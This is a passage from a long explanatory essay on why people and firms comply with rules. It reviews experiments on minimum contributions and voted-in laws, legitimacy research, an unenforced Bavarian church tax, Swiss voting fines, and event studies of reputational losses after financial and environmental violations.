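The effect can wear off, as *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) shows. In the experiment, groups of four played five phases of five periods each. Within a phase, nobody could contribute less than in the previous period, a rule modelled on the Paris climate agreement. Before each phase, every member proposed a minimum, and the lowest proposal became the group's minimum. In 22 groups, players had to contribute at least that much. In 18 others, players were told that they should contribute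 at least the minimum but could decide how far to follow the suggestion. Another 37 groups had no minimum.

Alt and colleagues measured cooperation on a scale where 0 is the selfish contribution and 100 is the one that would earn the group most. In the first phase, groups with a non-binding minimum scored 49, compared with 42 for groups with a binding minimum and 35 for groups with none. By the last phase, the non-binding groups had fallen to about 30 and the groups with no minimum to 19, while the groups with a binding minimum had risen to 55. Over the whole experiment, the non-binding groups scored about 10 points higher than those with no minimum. The difference was not statistically significant, though 18 non-binding groups could have been too few to detect a modest effect.

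Violations explain much of the fall. Each member who gave less than the non-binding minimum in one phase lowered the minimum the group set for the next phase by about 8 points. The other members also cut their contributions relative to the minimum by about 10 points per violator. Most of this reaction came from players who had complied at the start. In the last phase, the average player in these groups gave less than the minimum their group had just chosen.

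This mandate was weaker than Galbiati and Vertova's. It carried no penalty, the instructions called it a suggestion, and the least ambitious member set its level. Still, the result limits what a one-round experiment can prove, because students who first read a requirement of 16 tokens have not yet seen anyone ignore it.

### Minimums that nobody can disobey

In other experiments, the computer rejects any contribution below the minimum. These experiments can show how an enforced minimum affects over-compliance, but not whether people obey a rule they could break.

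*Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* (Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 144 students at Renmin University in Beijing. Each student played a one-round game in a group of four, once with no minimum contribution and once with a minimum of either 2 or 7 tokens out of 20. Half the students played with the minimum first. The minimum of 7 raised average contributions from 8.44 to 10.92, while the minimum of 2 left them almost unchanged, at 7.69 compared with 7.58.

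The low floor raised some students' contributions and lowered others'. Students who gave 2 tokens or fewer without a floor averaged 0.36 without it and 4.50 with it, more than it required. Students who gave more than 2 without a floor cut their average contribution from 10.76 to 9.10, though they could still have given as much as before. With the floor of 7, the average for students who gave more than 7 without a floor barely changed, from 12.40 to 12.00.

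Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025), in *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, found a more damaging effect when contributions went towards protecting the climate. They gave 309 participants at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic 1,000 crowns each (about €40) and asked how much they would spend on buying and permanently retiring carbon permits. One participant in ten had their decision carried out. Everyone knew that two others would see their photograph next to their contribution. Participants first chose freely, then chose again with minimum contributions of 100 and 300 crowns. The average contribution was 344 crowns with no minimum, 320 with the 100-crown minimum and 411 with the 300-crown minimum.

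A required minimum contribution, or floor, raises some contributions even if it changes nobody's attitude, so a fair benchmark has to include that increase. The third column of the table below is calculated from the published averages, assuming that everyone below the floor moves exactly to it and everyone else contributes the same as before. All figures are percentages of the money participants had. In Kocher and colleagues' second experiment, with 96 students, one randomly chosen member of each group decided whether the floor applied.

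| Experiment and floor | No floor | If only those below the floor moved | Observed with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, first experiment, 10% | 38 | 40 | 38 |
| Beijing, second experiment, 10% | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| Brno, carbon permits, 10% | 34 | 35 | 32 |
| Beijing, first experiment, 35% | 42 | 51 | 55 |
| Beijing, second experiment, 35% | 31 | 45 | 51 |
| Brno, carbon permits, 30% | 34 | 42 | 41 |

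With a low floor, contributions fell short of the benchmark every time, but the total was lower than with no floor only in Brno. With a higher floor, the total rose every time, and in Beijing it rose by more than the floor alone required. In the second Beijing experiment, students who had freely given more than 2 tokens cut their contributions, but by too little to be statistically significant.

Comparing generous and ungenerous people also exaggerates the reaction to a floor, because people who decide twice often choose slightly different amounts. Even without a floor, those who gave an unusually large amount when free to choose will tend to give less in the other decision, and those who gave little will tend to give more. The benchmark in the table avoids this problem because it compares whole samples. Abraham and colleagues also tested for it by asking 45 new participants to make the same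 free choice twice. Of those who first gave more than 100 crowns, 24 percent gave less the second time and 15 percent gave more. With the 100-crown floor in the main experiment, 34 percent gave less and 4 percent gave more. The floor therefore seems to have discouraged some generous people, but not everyone who gave less did so because of it.

People may also count a compulsory payment towards what they had planned to give. In a 1993 experiment by the economist James Andreoni, which Keser and colleagues describe, a compulsory contribution reduced voluntary giving by about 70 percent of the compulsory amount, so the total still rose. But simple substitution cannot explain the cuts in Brno, because the figures there include the compulsory part. Someone who had given 400 crowns and now counted the first 100 as compulsory would still give 400 in total.

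### When a floor becomes a target

Whether a floor raises the total depends on how many people it forces up, and by how much, compared with how much everyone else cuts back. The total rises if

(share below the floor × their average increase) > (share above the floor × their average cut).

In Brno, the 100-crown floor lowered the average contribution by 23 crowns. The 27 percent of participants who had freely given 100 crowns or less gave about 53 crowns more on average, but the other 73 percent gave about 51 crowns less. The 300-crown floor raised the average contribution by 68 crowns, because the 52 percent who had freely given 300 crowns or less gave about 153 crowns more, while the rest gave about 27 crowns less.

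A minimum that most people already exceed can therefore raise few contributions and could lower more. Generous people may take it as a sign of how much is enough. Kocher and colleagues suggest that it serves as a reference point, although they add that contributions did not bunch exactly at the minimum, as they would have if people had simply copied it. Participants' beliefs in Brno fit this explanation. In the part of the experiment where a random draw would decide the minimum, participants who had given more than 100 crowns expected others' contributions to fall by about 20 percent under the 100-crown minimum. Contributions in that part fell by less than 4 percent. Abraham and colleagues think this pessimism may have caused the cuts, but they acknowledge that people who had already decided to give less may have predicted that others would do the same. Letting groups vote on the minimum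 made no measurable difference to the cuts.

The way a requirement divides the burden also influences what people think they should give. Keser and colleagues gave the members of each group different amounts of money and enforced one of three sets of minimum contributions: the same amount for everyone, the same share of each player's money, or a share that rose with wealth. All three sets added up to the same total, and each minimum was lower than what players of that wealth had given on average without one. Only the rising shares increased total contributions significantly compared with no minimum. Richer players gave a larger share of their money than poorer ones under the rising shares, but a smaller share when everyone had to contribute the same amount. Players seem to have taken the minimums as a guide to how much each should give relative to the others, even beyond what was required.

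None of this shows that a low minimum lowers contributions when people are free to disobey it. In Galbiati and Vertova's one-round game, students with a minimum of 4 gave slightly more than those with none, though not significantly. When people can disobey a high minimum, the problem is violations. In Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch's experiment, players with higher obligations broke them more often, and in Alt and colleagues' groups, violations led others to contribute less. A demanding rule could therefore raise contributions sharply at first, then lose much of that gain once violations become visible, unless something stops them.

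The firms most like Brno's generous givers are those that already do more than a rule requires, such as the American mills that discharged well below their permitted limits. A new limit far above what such a mill already discharges would force no change there and might persuade its managers that they had been spending too much on treatment. We can't tell from these experiments whether managers would react that way. Abraham and colleagues propose telling people, when the minimum takes effect, what others are actually contributing, so that the generous don't assume everyone else has cut back. They propose this for individuals, but it would also be easy to try with firms.

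## Expectations about others, consent and the duty to obey

A law with a weak penalty may still persuade people that others will obey it, which gives conditional cooperators a reason to obey too. If the people bound by the law voted for it, their consent may also show that they intend to obey it. Some people obey because they think they should, whatever anyone else does. N in the extended condition includes all these motives. When an outside authority imposes the rule, consent is missing, but expectations and duty can still lead people to obey.

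### How a law changes expectations

Some laws hardly need a penalty. Once drivers expect everyone else to keep right, keeping right is safest, and the law only has to settle which side to use. Pollution and tax laws are harder to sustain without penalties, because each person gains by breaking them while others obey. Expecting others to obey increases compliance with these laws only if enough people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to obey if others do.

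Suppose ten firms face a law with a negligible fine. One obeys out of duty, six obey if they expect at least five of the ten to obey, and three never obey. If the firms expect only one of them to obey, only one does, but if they expect seven to obey, seven do. An announcement that shifted expectations could therefore raise compliance from one firm to seven without any change in the fine.

Duty can start the same process. If four of the six conditional firms came to obey out of duty, five firms would obey regardless, and the remaining two would join them once they knew that. Tyran and Feld describe this as a multiplier, in which the law reminds some people of what they ought to do and others follow their example. People in a large society can't watch each other as villagers can, so they have to guess what others will do. Tyran and Feld suggest that a referendum might improve their guesses.

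### Voting on a weak law

They tested this on 102 students at the University of St. Gallen, using the three-player game described earlier, in which the mild sanction was 4 points and the severe sanction was 14. The experimenters imposed the rules on 42 of the students. These students decided how much to contribute under no law, the mild law and the severe law, and learned the results only at the end.

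The other 60 voted on each law, and a majority of the group decided whether it passed. Before knowing the outcome, they stated what they would contribute for every possible number of yes votes from their two partners. Half voted for the mild law and 70 percent for the severe one. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the 20 points.

| Who decided | No law in force | Mild law in force | Severe law in force |
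|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 30 | 38 | 93 |
| Group, voting on the mild law | 22 | 64 | – |
| Group, voting on the severe law | 15 | – | 96 |

The imposed mild law made no statistically significant difference. Fifteen of the 42 students obeyed it fully. When groups had voted the same law in, 21 of 36 students obeyed it, though 10 contributed nothing and paid the sanction.

Comparing 64 percent with 22 percent exaggerates the accepted law's effect, because voting a law down may itself discourage people. It is safer to compare 64 percent with the 38 percent under the imposed mild law. That difference is only just significant at the 5 percent level and comes from fewer than 80 students. These figures are from the 2002 working paper. Tyran and Feld reach the same conclusions in the published 2006 article, where they find that an imposed mild law does not achieve compliance, while a self-imposed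 one greatly improves it.

The failure of the imposed law seems at odds with Galbiati and Vertova's result, where a required minimum raised contributions from 42 to 75 percent without a vote. The wording may explain some of the difference. Tyran and Feld's instructions called the sanction a "deduction", so their players may have seen it as a price for keeping their money, while Galbiati and Vertova's players saw a requirement. Tyran and Feld's law also required players to contribute everything they had, with no credit for contributing part of it.

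Differences in generosity between groups do not explain why those that passed the mild law contributed more. Tyran and Feld separated the players by how they had voted. Those who voted yes contributed 62 percent if the law passed and 17 percent if it failed, while those who voted no contributed 68 percent and 23 percent. If generosity alone explained the result, the yes-voters' contributions would have stayed high even when the law failed.

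The check cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of learning how others voted. For a yes-voter, the law passed if at least one partner also voted yes and failed if neither did. A yes-voter who learned that the law was in force therefore also learned that at least one partner had voted for it.

### What a yes vote is worth

Players expected more from partners who had voted for the mild law. On average, they expected their partners to contribute about 25 percent of their points when neither had voted for it and about 95 percent when both had. Players who expected more also contributed more themselves, and this correlation was stronger when players voted on the mild law (0.65) than when the experimenters imposed it (0.33). Tyran and Feld conclude that players interpreted a yes vote as a commitment, and that conditional cooperators responded to it.

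Players overestimated how much a vote for the mild law committed someone to contributing. Where the law passed, players who had voted for it contributed no more than those who had voted against it, and the average contribution was well below the 95 percent that players expected from two supporters.

Someone who plans to break the law can also have a reason to vote for it. Suppose a player intends to contribute nothing, and the other two would raise their contributions from 22 to 64 percent if the law passed. Each of them would give 8.4 points more, so the free rider would gain 8.4 points from the pot and lose 4 to the sanction. Public support for a weak rule may therefore be insincere, including when companies endorse regulation.

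Tyran and Feld's players never encountered a partner who voted for the rule and then kept his money. In Alt and colleagues' repeated game, every member had proposed at least the non-binding minimum, but their consent did not sustain compliance once they saw others ignoring the rule.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive but hard to interpret. Tyran and Feld cite the economist Pranab Bardhan's study of 48 irrigation systems in southern India, based on interviews with 480 farmers. Those who said most farmers had helped to make the rules thought better of the rules and of their neighbours' compliance, and their canals were in better repair. Taking part may have made farmers more careful, or villages whose farmers already cooperate well may find it easier both to write rules together and to look after a canal.

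### Legitimacy and fair procedure

The no-voters in St. Gallen obeyed the mild law about as much as its supporters did, as the psychologist Tom Tyler's theory would predict. Tyler argues that people obey authorities they regard as legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed. He argues that they judge legitimacy largely by procedural justice, which is whether the authority hears them out, treats them with respect and applies its rules evenly. On this account, someone who loses a fair vote still has a reason to comply.

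Tyler's main early evidence came from interviews with Chicago residents, reported in his 1990 book, also called *Why People Obey the Law*. He asked about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and illegal parking. People who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking these laws less often, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught.

But a conscientious person may respect the police and also drive slowly, without the respect causing the slow driving. Someone fined for speeding may think less of the police as a result, so that the offence influences the opinion. People who want to seem respectable may also overstate both their respect for the law and their obedience in self-reports. Tyler interviewed some residents again a year later, which helps to establish what came first but does not rule out a lasting trait that influences both answers.

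In a 2017 review of this literature, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep found that people who feel fairly treated tend to regard the police as legitimate, and that those who do usually report obeying more. But they found that it had not been established that changing how officials treat people makes them more law-abiding. Experiments have mostly measured opinions. In a randomised trial in Queensland, officers who followed a respectful script at roadside breath tests improved drivers' views of the police, but a similar trial in Scotland did not reproduce the benefit.

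The St. Gallen vote also leaves it unclear why no-voters obeyed the law. They may have obeyed because the vote was fair or because they expected the others to obey. In a group of three, a no-voter sees the law pass only if both partners voted for it, and in that case players expected their partners to contribute almost everything. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show players the same votes and let a random draw decide whether the law took effect by vote or by order.

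### Fines and punishment by peers

Outside anonymous experiments, people who break a rule may also face anger from those around them. A legal fine could strengthen this informal pressure by making clear what counts as wrong. The fine could also weaken the pressure, because a neighbour who expects the state to deal with an offender may see less need to act. Kube and Traxler (2010), in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement*, tested which effect is stronger.

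They had 96 students in Bonn play Fischbacher and colleagues' version of the public goods game, in groups of four with 20 tokens each. After seeing the contributions, players could assign punishment points to one another. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. In the version with a law, each player also had a 1-in-8 chance of being inspected and, if inspected, lost 1.2 tokens for every token their contribution fell short of 20. The law was mild, because the expected fine for contributing nothing was 3 tokens, while contributing everything cost a net 12.

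Contributions would probably differ with and without the law, and people punish free riders more than generous players. Kube and Traxler therefore showed each player eleven sets of contributions by the other three, only one of them real, and asked how much the player would punish in each case. The ten invented sets were comparable with and without the law. Players spent half the session with the law and half without it, some starting with it and others without.

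| Order | Average contribution, first half | Average contribution, second half | Punishment points per target, first half | Punishment points per target, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law added halfway | 11.8 | 15.3 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Law removed halfway | 15.1 | 13.1 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The punishment figures are averages over the invented sets. In the first half, players with a law assigned 18 percent fewer punishment points than players without one. This difference is not statistically significant in a simple comparison, and is only weakly significant after adjusting for how much less the target contributed than the punisher. Kube and Traxler conclude that legal sanctions partly replace social ones.

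They also infer that people who have left punishment to an authority do not resume punishing when the authority disappears, since punishment fell further after the law was removed. But punishment fell in the second half whichever version came first, so students may have tired of paying for it. The evidence that the law raised contributions is stronger, because contributions were higher with the law in both orders.

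The increase need not come from a sense of duty. Keeping back one more token gained a player 0.6 tokens after allowing for the smaller return from the pot. Kube and Traxler estimate that this also drew about 0.06 extra punishment points from each of the other three players, which cost the player 0.54 tokens. Free riding was therefore still slightly profitable without the law, but the expected fine added 0.15 tokens to the cost and made it unprofitable. A fine far too small to deter free riding on its own could do so because peers were already punishing it, although the margins are narrow and the estimates uncertain.

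Players also spent less on punishing each other. For the real contributions, average punishment fell from 0.71 points to 0.30, partly because there was less free riding to punish. Average earnings rose by a third, before counting the cost of running the legal system. In the extended condition, punishment by peers is closer to reputational loss than to N, because other people impose it and can do so only if they learn of the violation.

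### A tax that nobody enforced

Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of two books on why people obey the law, questions whether penalties are the typical reason. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, used a church tax in Bavaria to count how many people pay when there is no penalty. The Protestant church collects this local tax from its members in one metropolitan area, who owe between €5 and €100 a year, depending on income. Each May the church asks them by letter to assess their own income and transfer the right amount. It had the legal right to check their figures against state income tax records but had never done so.

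Dwenger and colleagues linked the church's accounts to those records, so they knew what each person owed and paid. Because p was zero, deterrence cannot explain why anyone paid a bill they would not otherwise have paid. The church also kept payments private, so concern for reputation can explain little of this compliance. The shares below are calculated from the results for members who received the usual letter in 2012.

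| Payment | Share of members |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| Something, but less than they owed | 6% |
| Exactly what they owed | 12% |
| More than they owed | 9% |

About one member in five therefore paid in full without enforcement. Few seem to have paid because they wrongly feared an audit. One version of the letter told members that the church did not verify anyone's income, and this changed the compliance rate only slightly.

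The members who overpaid are weak evidence for a duty to obey the law. They gave 47 percent more than they owed on average, and the church encouraged them to treat the excess as a donation, so many of them might have given money even without a tax. Those who paid the exact amount are stronger evidence. Someone who only wanted to support the parish could have given any amount, and there is no obvious reason why so many would choose exactly what they owed. Dwenger and colleagues attribute the exact payments to a duty to comply.

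Alternatively, members willing to give may have used the schedule as a guide to a suitable amount, much as contributors in other experiments seem to have treated a minimum as a reference point. In the published article, which has the same title, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) claim more cautiously that duty may account for a significant part of the voluntary compliance.

The people who don't pay tend to be the same from year to year. Those who underpaid in 2011 had underpaid in 2.8 of the previous three years on average. Older members were more likely to overpay, while wage earners and people liable for business tax were more likely to underpay. Past behaviour predicted payment much better than any of these characteristics.

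Some non-payers may not have understood that they owed anything. The usual letter put the deadline and the tax schedule on its second page. Dwenger and colleagues sent other members a shorter letter with both on the front, one of twelve new versions in an experiment covering 35,603 people. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run policy trials, summarized the experiment in *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*. It reports that previous underpayers who got the shorter letter were 2.7 percent less likely to underpay and increased their payments by 43 percent. The increase started from a very low base, since the average underpayer who got the usual letter left 96 percent of the bill unpaid.

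Other versions included a warning that the church would check one member in ten, one in five or one in two. These warnings raised payments among people who had previously underpaid and made little difference to those who had overpaid. The threat of an audit therefore increased payments without noticeably reducing what people paid voluntarily.

Some letters offered payers a chance of a cash prize or of public thanks in a newspaper. These rewards led previous overpayers to give more, but made previous underpayers slightly more likely to underpay and 16 percent less likely to increase their payment. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that a reward makes a tax look voluntary. If so, the legal duty to pay had still somewhat influenced people who mostly ignored it.

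The one-in-five figure is not a reliable estimate of how often people obey laws in general. Church members can resign to escape the tax, and their money stays mostly in their own parish. They are not unusually devout, however, as fewer than 9 percent attend services. The tax was also small, at most €100, so the figure cannot show how quickly even a strong sense of duty might give way if obeying cost thousands of euros.

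### Letters that appeal to duty

Many tax authorities have tried to strengthen these motives by writing to taxpayers about fairness, public services or the honesty of others. Economists who pooled the randomised trials found that such letters were ineffective on average. Letters that mentioned audits or penalties raised the probability of compliance by only 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than letters without threats. That advantage probably fades quickly, and selective reporting of successful trials exaggerates it.

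The Bavarian letters fit this pattern. One told members that their money funded the work of their own parish, and another that people who paid the tax the year before had paid €31 on average. Neither had much effect. But Dwenger and colleagues cite a British trial in which messages about other taxpayers and public services led people to pay sooner.

Duty may still matter despite these results. People with a strong sense of duty have usually paid already, so a letter can only influence those who lack it or need reminding. Most taxpayers also know that taxes pay for public services, so a paragraph in the letter repeating this gives them little reason to change their minds.

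Telling people how others behave raises a different difficulty, because the true figures may discourage them. The Bavarian letter gave the average for those who had paid something, and left out that nearly three-quarters paid nothing. In a trial with people suspected of evading television licence fees, information about others' behaviour did not raise compliance overall, but it did in municipalities where residents believed evasion was common, probably because the figures were better than they had feared. Conditional cooperators would respond this way, and a regulator who published a low compliance rate could expect compliance to fall.

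### One-franc fines for not voting

Letters change how an authority describes an obligation, whereas some Swiss cantons removed the obligation itself. In 1951, five cantons fined citizens who did not vote, usually one franc, or less than a dollar. Four later abolished both the duty to vote and the fine. *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (Funk, 2004) compared turnout in these cantons with turnout elsewhere in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, allowing for age, education, unemployment, population and nationwide trends.

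After abolition, turnout fell by about 10 percentage points on average, or 6 points when cantons are weighted by size. Funk argues that the loss of a one-franc fine can't explain this, because postal voting saved people far more than a franc's worth of trouble and had no significant effect on turnout. In her view, voting fell because the law no longer defined it as a duty. The published article of the same title (Funk 2007) reaches the same conclusion.

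Postal voting may have removed a social reason to vote as well as reducing the effort, because neighbours can see who goes to the polling station but not who posts a ballot. The two effects could have cancelled out, in which case the postal voting result would not show that people ignore small amounts of effort.

The drop in turnout also varied widely between cantons. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 percentage points in Aargau, 7 to 11 in St. Gallen and 5 to 8 in Thurgau, but hardly at all in Zurich. In St. Gallen turnout had already dropped sharply before the change, which suggests that the canton gave up the duty because people were ignoring it. When Funk allowed each canton its own long-run trend, only Aargau still showed a large effect. Her evidence therefore depends heavily on one canton, and she warns that four changes in the law are too few for definite conclusions.

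Aargau also had the highest compliance, with about 80 percent voting while the duty was in force, compared with 40 to 50 percent in the other three cantons. Abolition led only about one in five of Aargau's voters to stop voting, so most would have voted without the duty. A high compliance rate under a weak law can therefore greatly overstate how many people comply because of it.

A one-franc fine is still a form of enforcement. Authorities billed people annually or added the fine to their tax demand, and in some places a local officer came to the door to collect it. Funk acknowledges that this reminded people of their duty every year and that the collectors knew who had not voted. People may therefore have voted to avoid embarrassment as well as out of conscience.

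A law in the Indian state of Karnataka comes closer to a pure statement of duty, because it made voting compulsory in 2015 without penalising non-voters. Turnout in village elections rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points, according to the University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*, a summary of research by the political scientist Shane Singh and others. A general decline in voting cannot explain both this rise after a duty was introduced and the Swiss evidence, which comes from removing one.

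Many people already thought they ought to vote, which may be why a law without force could influence voting. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2010) use a mathematical model in *Inexpressive Law* to show that a new law can fail to change values when it conflicts with settled social norms. Tyran and Feld likewise doubt that legislators can easily create norms that have no roots in a community. In their game, everyone could see that the group did best if all contributed. When the people bound by a rule disagree about whether it does any good, a weak law has much less agreement to support it, and publishing the result of a close vote could make the disagreement plain to everyone.

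## Reputational losses from customers, investors and the public

Managers who feel no duty to obey a rule, and who expect their rivals to break it, may still comply if exposure would lose them business. In the extended condition, this motive is represented by qL, the chance of exposure multiplied by the reputational loss. Financial economists' estimates of L for several kinds of offence range from many times the legal penalty to nothing measurable.

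### From violation to lost business

Suppose a bank sells savings products that are riskier than its staff admit. It loses no customers over this until someone finds out, perhaps a regulator, an auditor or an employee. Whoever finds out must then make it public, and customers must believe it. Finally, people who deal with the bank must change their terms. Customers may leave or demand lower charges, lenders may ask for more interest, and staff may want higher pay.

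The chance of a reputational loss shrinks at each step. If someone detects the practice with probability 0.3, publishes it with probability 0.5 and convinces customers with probability 0.8, the bank has a 12 percent chance of suffering the loss. A £50 million loss would then count for only £6 million in its decision.

### Measuring the loss with an event study

Lost customers reduce profits over many years, so nobody can measure the total damage when the news breaks. Economists estimate it from the share price instead, because the price reflects what investors expect the company to earn. An event study measures how far the price moves when the news appears, beyond what movements in the wider market would explain.

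Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, calculate a share's abnormal return on a given day as

AR = R − α − βRₘ,

where R is the share's return that day and Rₘ is the return on the whole market. The constants α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market, and come from the 260 trading days that end two days before the announcement. Adding up the abnormal returns for the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after gives the total reaction.

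Suppose a bank is worth £1 billion, with α equal to zero and β equal to 1.2. Over the three days the market falls by 0.5 percent and the bank's shares fall by 3.6 percent. The market's fall accounts for 0.6 percentage points of that, so the abnormal fall is 3 percent, or £30 million. The regulator has fined the bank £2 million and ordered it to pay customers £5 million, and the bank must spend £7 million on replacing its sales system. The remaining £16 million is the estimated reputational loss, eight times the fine.

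This remainder includes anything else that worried investors. If the bank must also withdraw a product that would have earned it £10 million, the reputational loss is only £6 million. The method can also understate the loss. If investors already thought there was a 50% chance of such an announcement, the share price already reflected half the damage, and a fall of £30 million would mean total damage of £60 million.

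### Accounting fraud in the United States

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines all 585 enforcement actions for false accounting that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002. News of these cases came out in stages, often over several years, so the paper adds together the abnormal stock returns on the dates of the first sign of trouble, the investigation, the charges, any investor lawsuits and the outcome. The 384 firms with complete data lost an average of 38 percent of their market value.

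Some of that fall reflects the earlier overpricing of the shares rather than damage to the firm's reputation. Suppose a firm has assets of $100 and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets. If managers report assets of $110, the firm's value rises from $150 to $165, and it will fall by $15 when the truth emerges even if its reputation is unharmed. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction by multiplying each firm's largest annual write-off by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

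| Part of the loss | Total for 384 firms | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fines and repayments | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
| Settlements with investors | $8.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Correction of inflated share prices | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Remainder, attributed to reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

The reputational loss was about 7.5 times all legal penalties combined and about 20 times the regulatory payments alone. Regulators imposed monetary penalties on only 47 of the 585 firms, and the median penalty was $890,000. Expected fines alone would therefore have given American companies little reason to keep honest accounts.

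The public could also find out without regulators. Karpoff and colleagues identified what triggered 371 of the cases, and in 194 of them it was the firm's own disclosure of an accounting irregularity. So in accounting, q can be well above p.

The weakest part of the calculation is the correction for inflated prices. False accounts can hide a failing business, and investors who discover this will lower their forecasts as well as their valuation of the assets. About a third of the firms filed for bankruptcy during the study period. But when Karpoff and colleagues raised the ratio of market to book value by half, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. On their figures, the correction would have to be 3.7 times their estimate to eliminate the reputational loss. Among the 194 firms that survived the enforcement process, reputation accounted for an even larger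 share of the loss, 73 percent.

Their definition of reputation, though, includes the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls. A firm would bear these even if nobody thought less of it, so some of the $101.5 billion falls outside L as defined here.

### Financial sanctions in Britain

Armour and colleagues had cleaner data because, until about 2011, Britain's Financial Services Authority normally announced a case only after it had finished investigating and set the fine and compensation. Shareholder lawsuits were also practically unknown, so investors learned of the offence and its legal cost on the same day. *The Times* wrote in 2009 that firms regarded the threat of these fines as "a footling expense".

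The researchers started with 341 cases from the authority and the London Stock Exchange. They removed individuals and unlisted companies, then cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else might have moved the share price, which left 40. In 26 of these the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling unsuitable mortgage policies or delaying bad news. In the other 14 the firm had harmed outsiders, as when a bank neglected its checks for money laundering.

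All the figures in the table are averages, as percentages of the firm's market value.

| Cases | Abnormal change in share price | Fine | Compensation | Change left after subtracting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |
| Customers or investors harmed (26) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Outsiders harmed (14) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.43 |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine. The article's conclusion gives nine as the ratio of the loss to fines and compensation combined, but the article's averages put that ratio at about five. When customers or investors were the victims, the loss was about 7.5 times the fine and compensation combined, close to Karpoff and colleagues' ratio for American accounting fraud.

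Lost profits from the banned activity do not seem to explain the result. Armour and colleagues compared offences that clearly made money, such as misleading advertising, with offences that did not, such as failing to protect customers' data. The loss was no larger for the profitable offences.

### Harm to trading partners and harm to strangers

Customers' self-interest explains the difference between the two groups of British cases. A customer who learns that a bank misled other customers has reason to fear the same treatment, and will leave or ask for better terms. If the bank instead failed to spot a money launderer, the customer may disapprove but still gets the same service as before. On this view, markets punish a firm for harming its trading partners (its customers, investors, suppliers and employees) and largely ignore harm to anyone else.

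Pollution is a good test because most of its victims have no dealings with the firm. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' share prices fell when the news broke, but by amounts that were similar to the legal penalties and related to their size. They concluded that the law, rather than reputation, disciplines polluters. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalty data for 148.

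Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this result with the original data. With newer cases, they found smaller falls in share price and again no significant reputational penalty on average. Wehrly also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent.

Findings from 2025 are less consistent. One study found that investors reacted more strongly to environmental sanctions against firms with a reputation for environmental responsibility. Another study, of listed American companies, found no significant short-term effect on share prices but lower revenue over the long run. The lower revenue could mean that customers react slowly, in ways investors fail to foresee, but a firm that cuts production to comply would also sell less.

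Polluters and accounting fraudsters differ in many ways besides whom they harm, so comparing them cannot prove that the victim's identity explains the difference in their reputational losses. The British comparison is better because it uses the same method and mostly the same regulator for both kinds of harm. The gap between the two kinds is statistically significant, and it falls from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 when Armour and colleagues control for payment size, firm size, industry and whether the case came after the 2007 financial crisis began.

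Fourteen cases are too few to establish that a firm loses no value when it harms outsiders. The standard error of the estimated loss is about 1 percentage point, so the data cannot exclude a real loss of 1 percent of the firm's value, five times the average fine. Armour and colleagues also suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator had found nothing worse. They still found no sign of a loss when they restored the less reliable cases, which brought the number with outside victims to 23.

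This weakens the reputational explanation for why the factory owner would buy the $100,000 filter. The expected fine falls $80,000 short of the filter's price. If the public hears of a violation only when the regulator imposes the $200,000 fine, q is one in ten, and L must be $800,000, or four times the fine, to close the gap. The average British financial firm lost more than four times its fine, but the average polluter lost nothing measurable beyond its penalties. The finding on polluters also supports Atkinson's assumption that they suffer no meaningful reputational loss. However, these studies cover listed companies, and a small factory may depend more on its neighbours' goodwill.

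A column on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, concludes from the British study that penalties should be much larger when the victims are outsiders. It notes that regulators later imposed far heavier fines on banks for misconduct in the LIBOR and foreign exchange markets. The same reasoning applies to any AI safety rule that mainly protects people who have never dealt with the developer.

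### Press releases about workplace safety

Event studies measure how much a firm loses when its violations are exposed, but not whether fear of that loss makes other firms comply. Every company in these samples had broken the rules, so the risk to its reputation had not deterred it. Its managers may have expected to escape detection or underestimated the damage. Firms with more to lose may have complied and therefore not appeared in the data.

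Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, looked at conduct directly. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace-safety law in the United States, began issuing press releases about violators. It did so for cases with fines of at least $40,000 and sent the releases to local media and industry publications, according to *'Regulation by Shaming'*, an account of the research in the trade magazine Safety+Health.

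The threshold created something close to an experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 has probably done much the same as one fined $39,000, but OSHA would publicise only the larger fine. Johnson could compare what happened at other workplaces after cases just above and just below the threshold. Because the fines were almost the same, any difference should come from the publicity.

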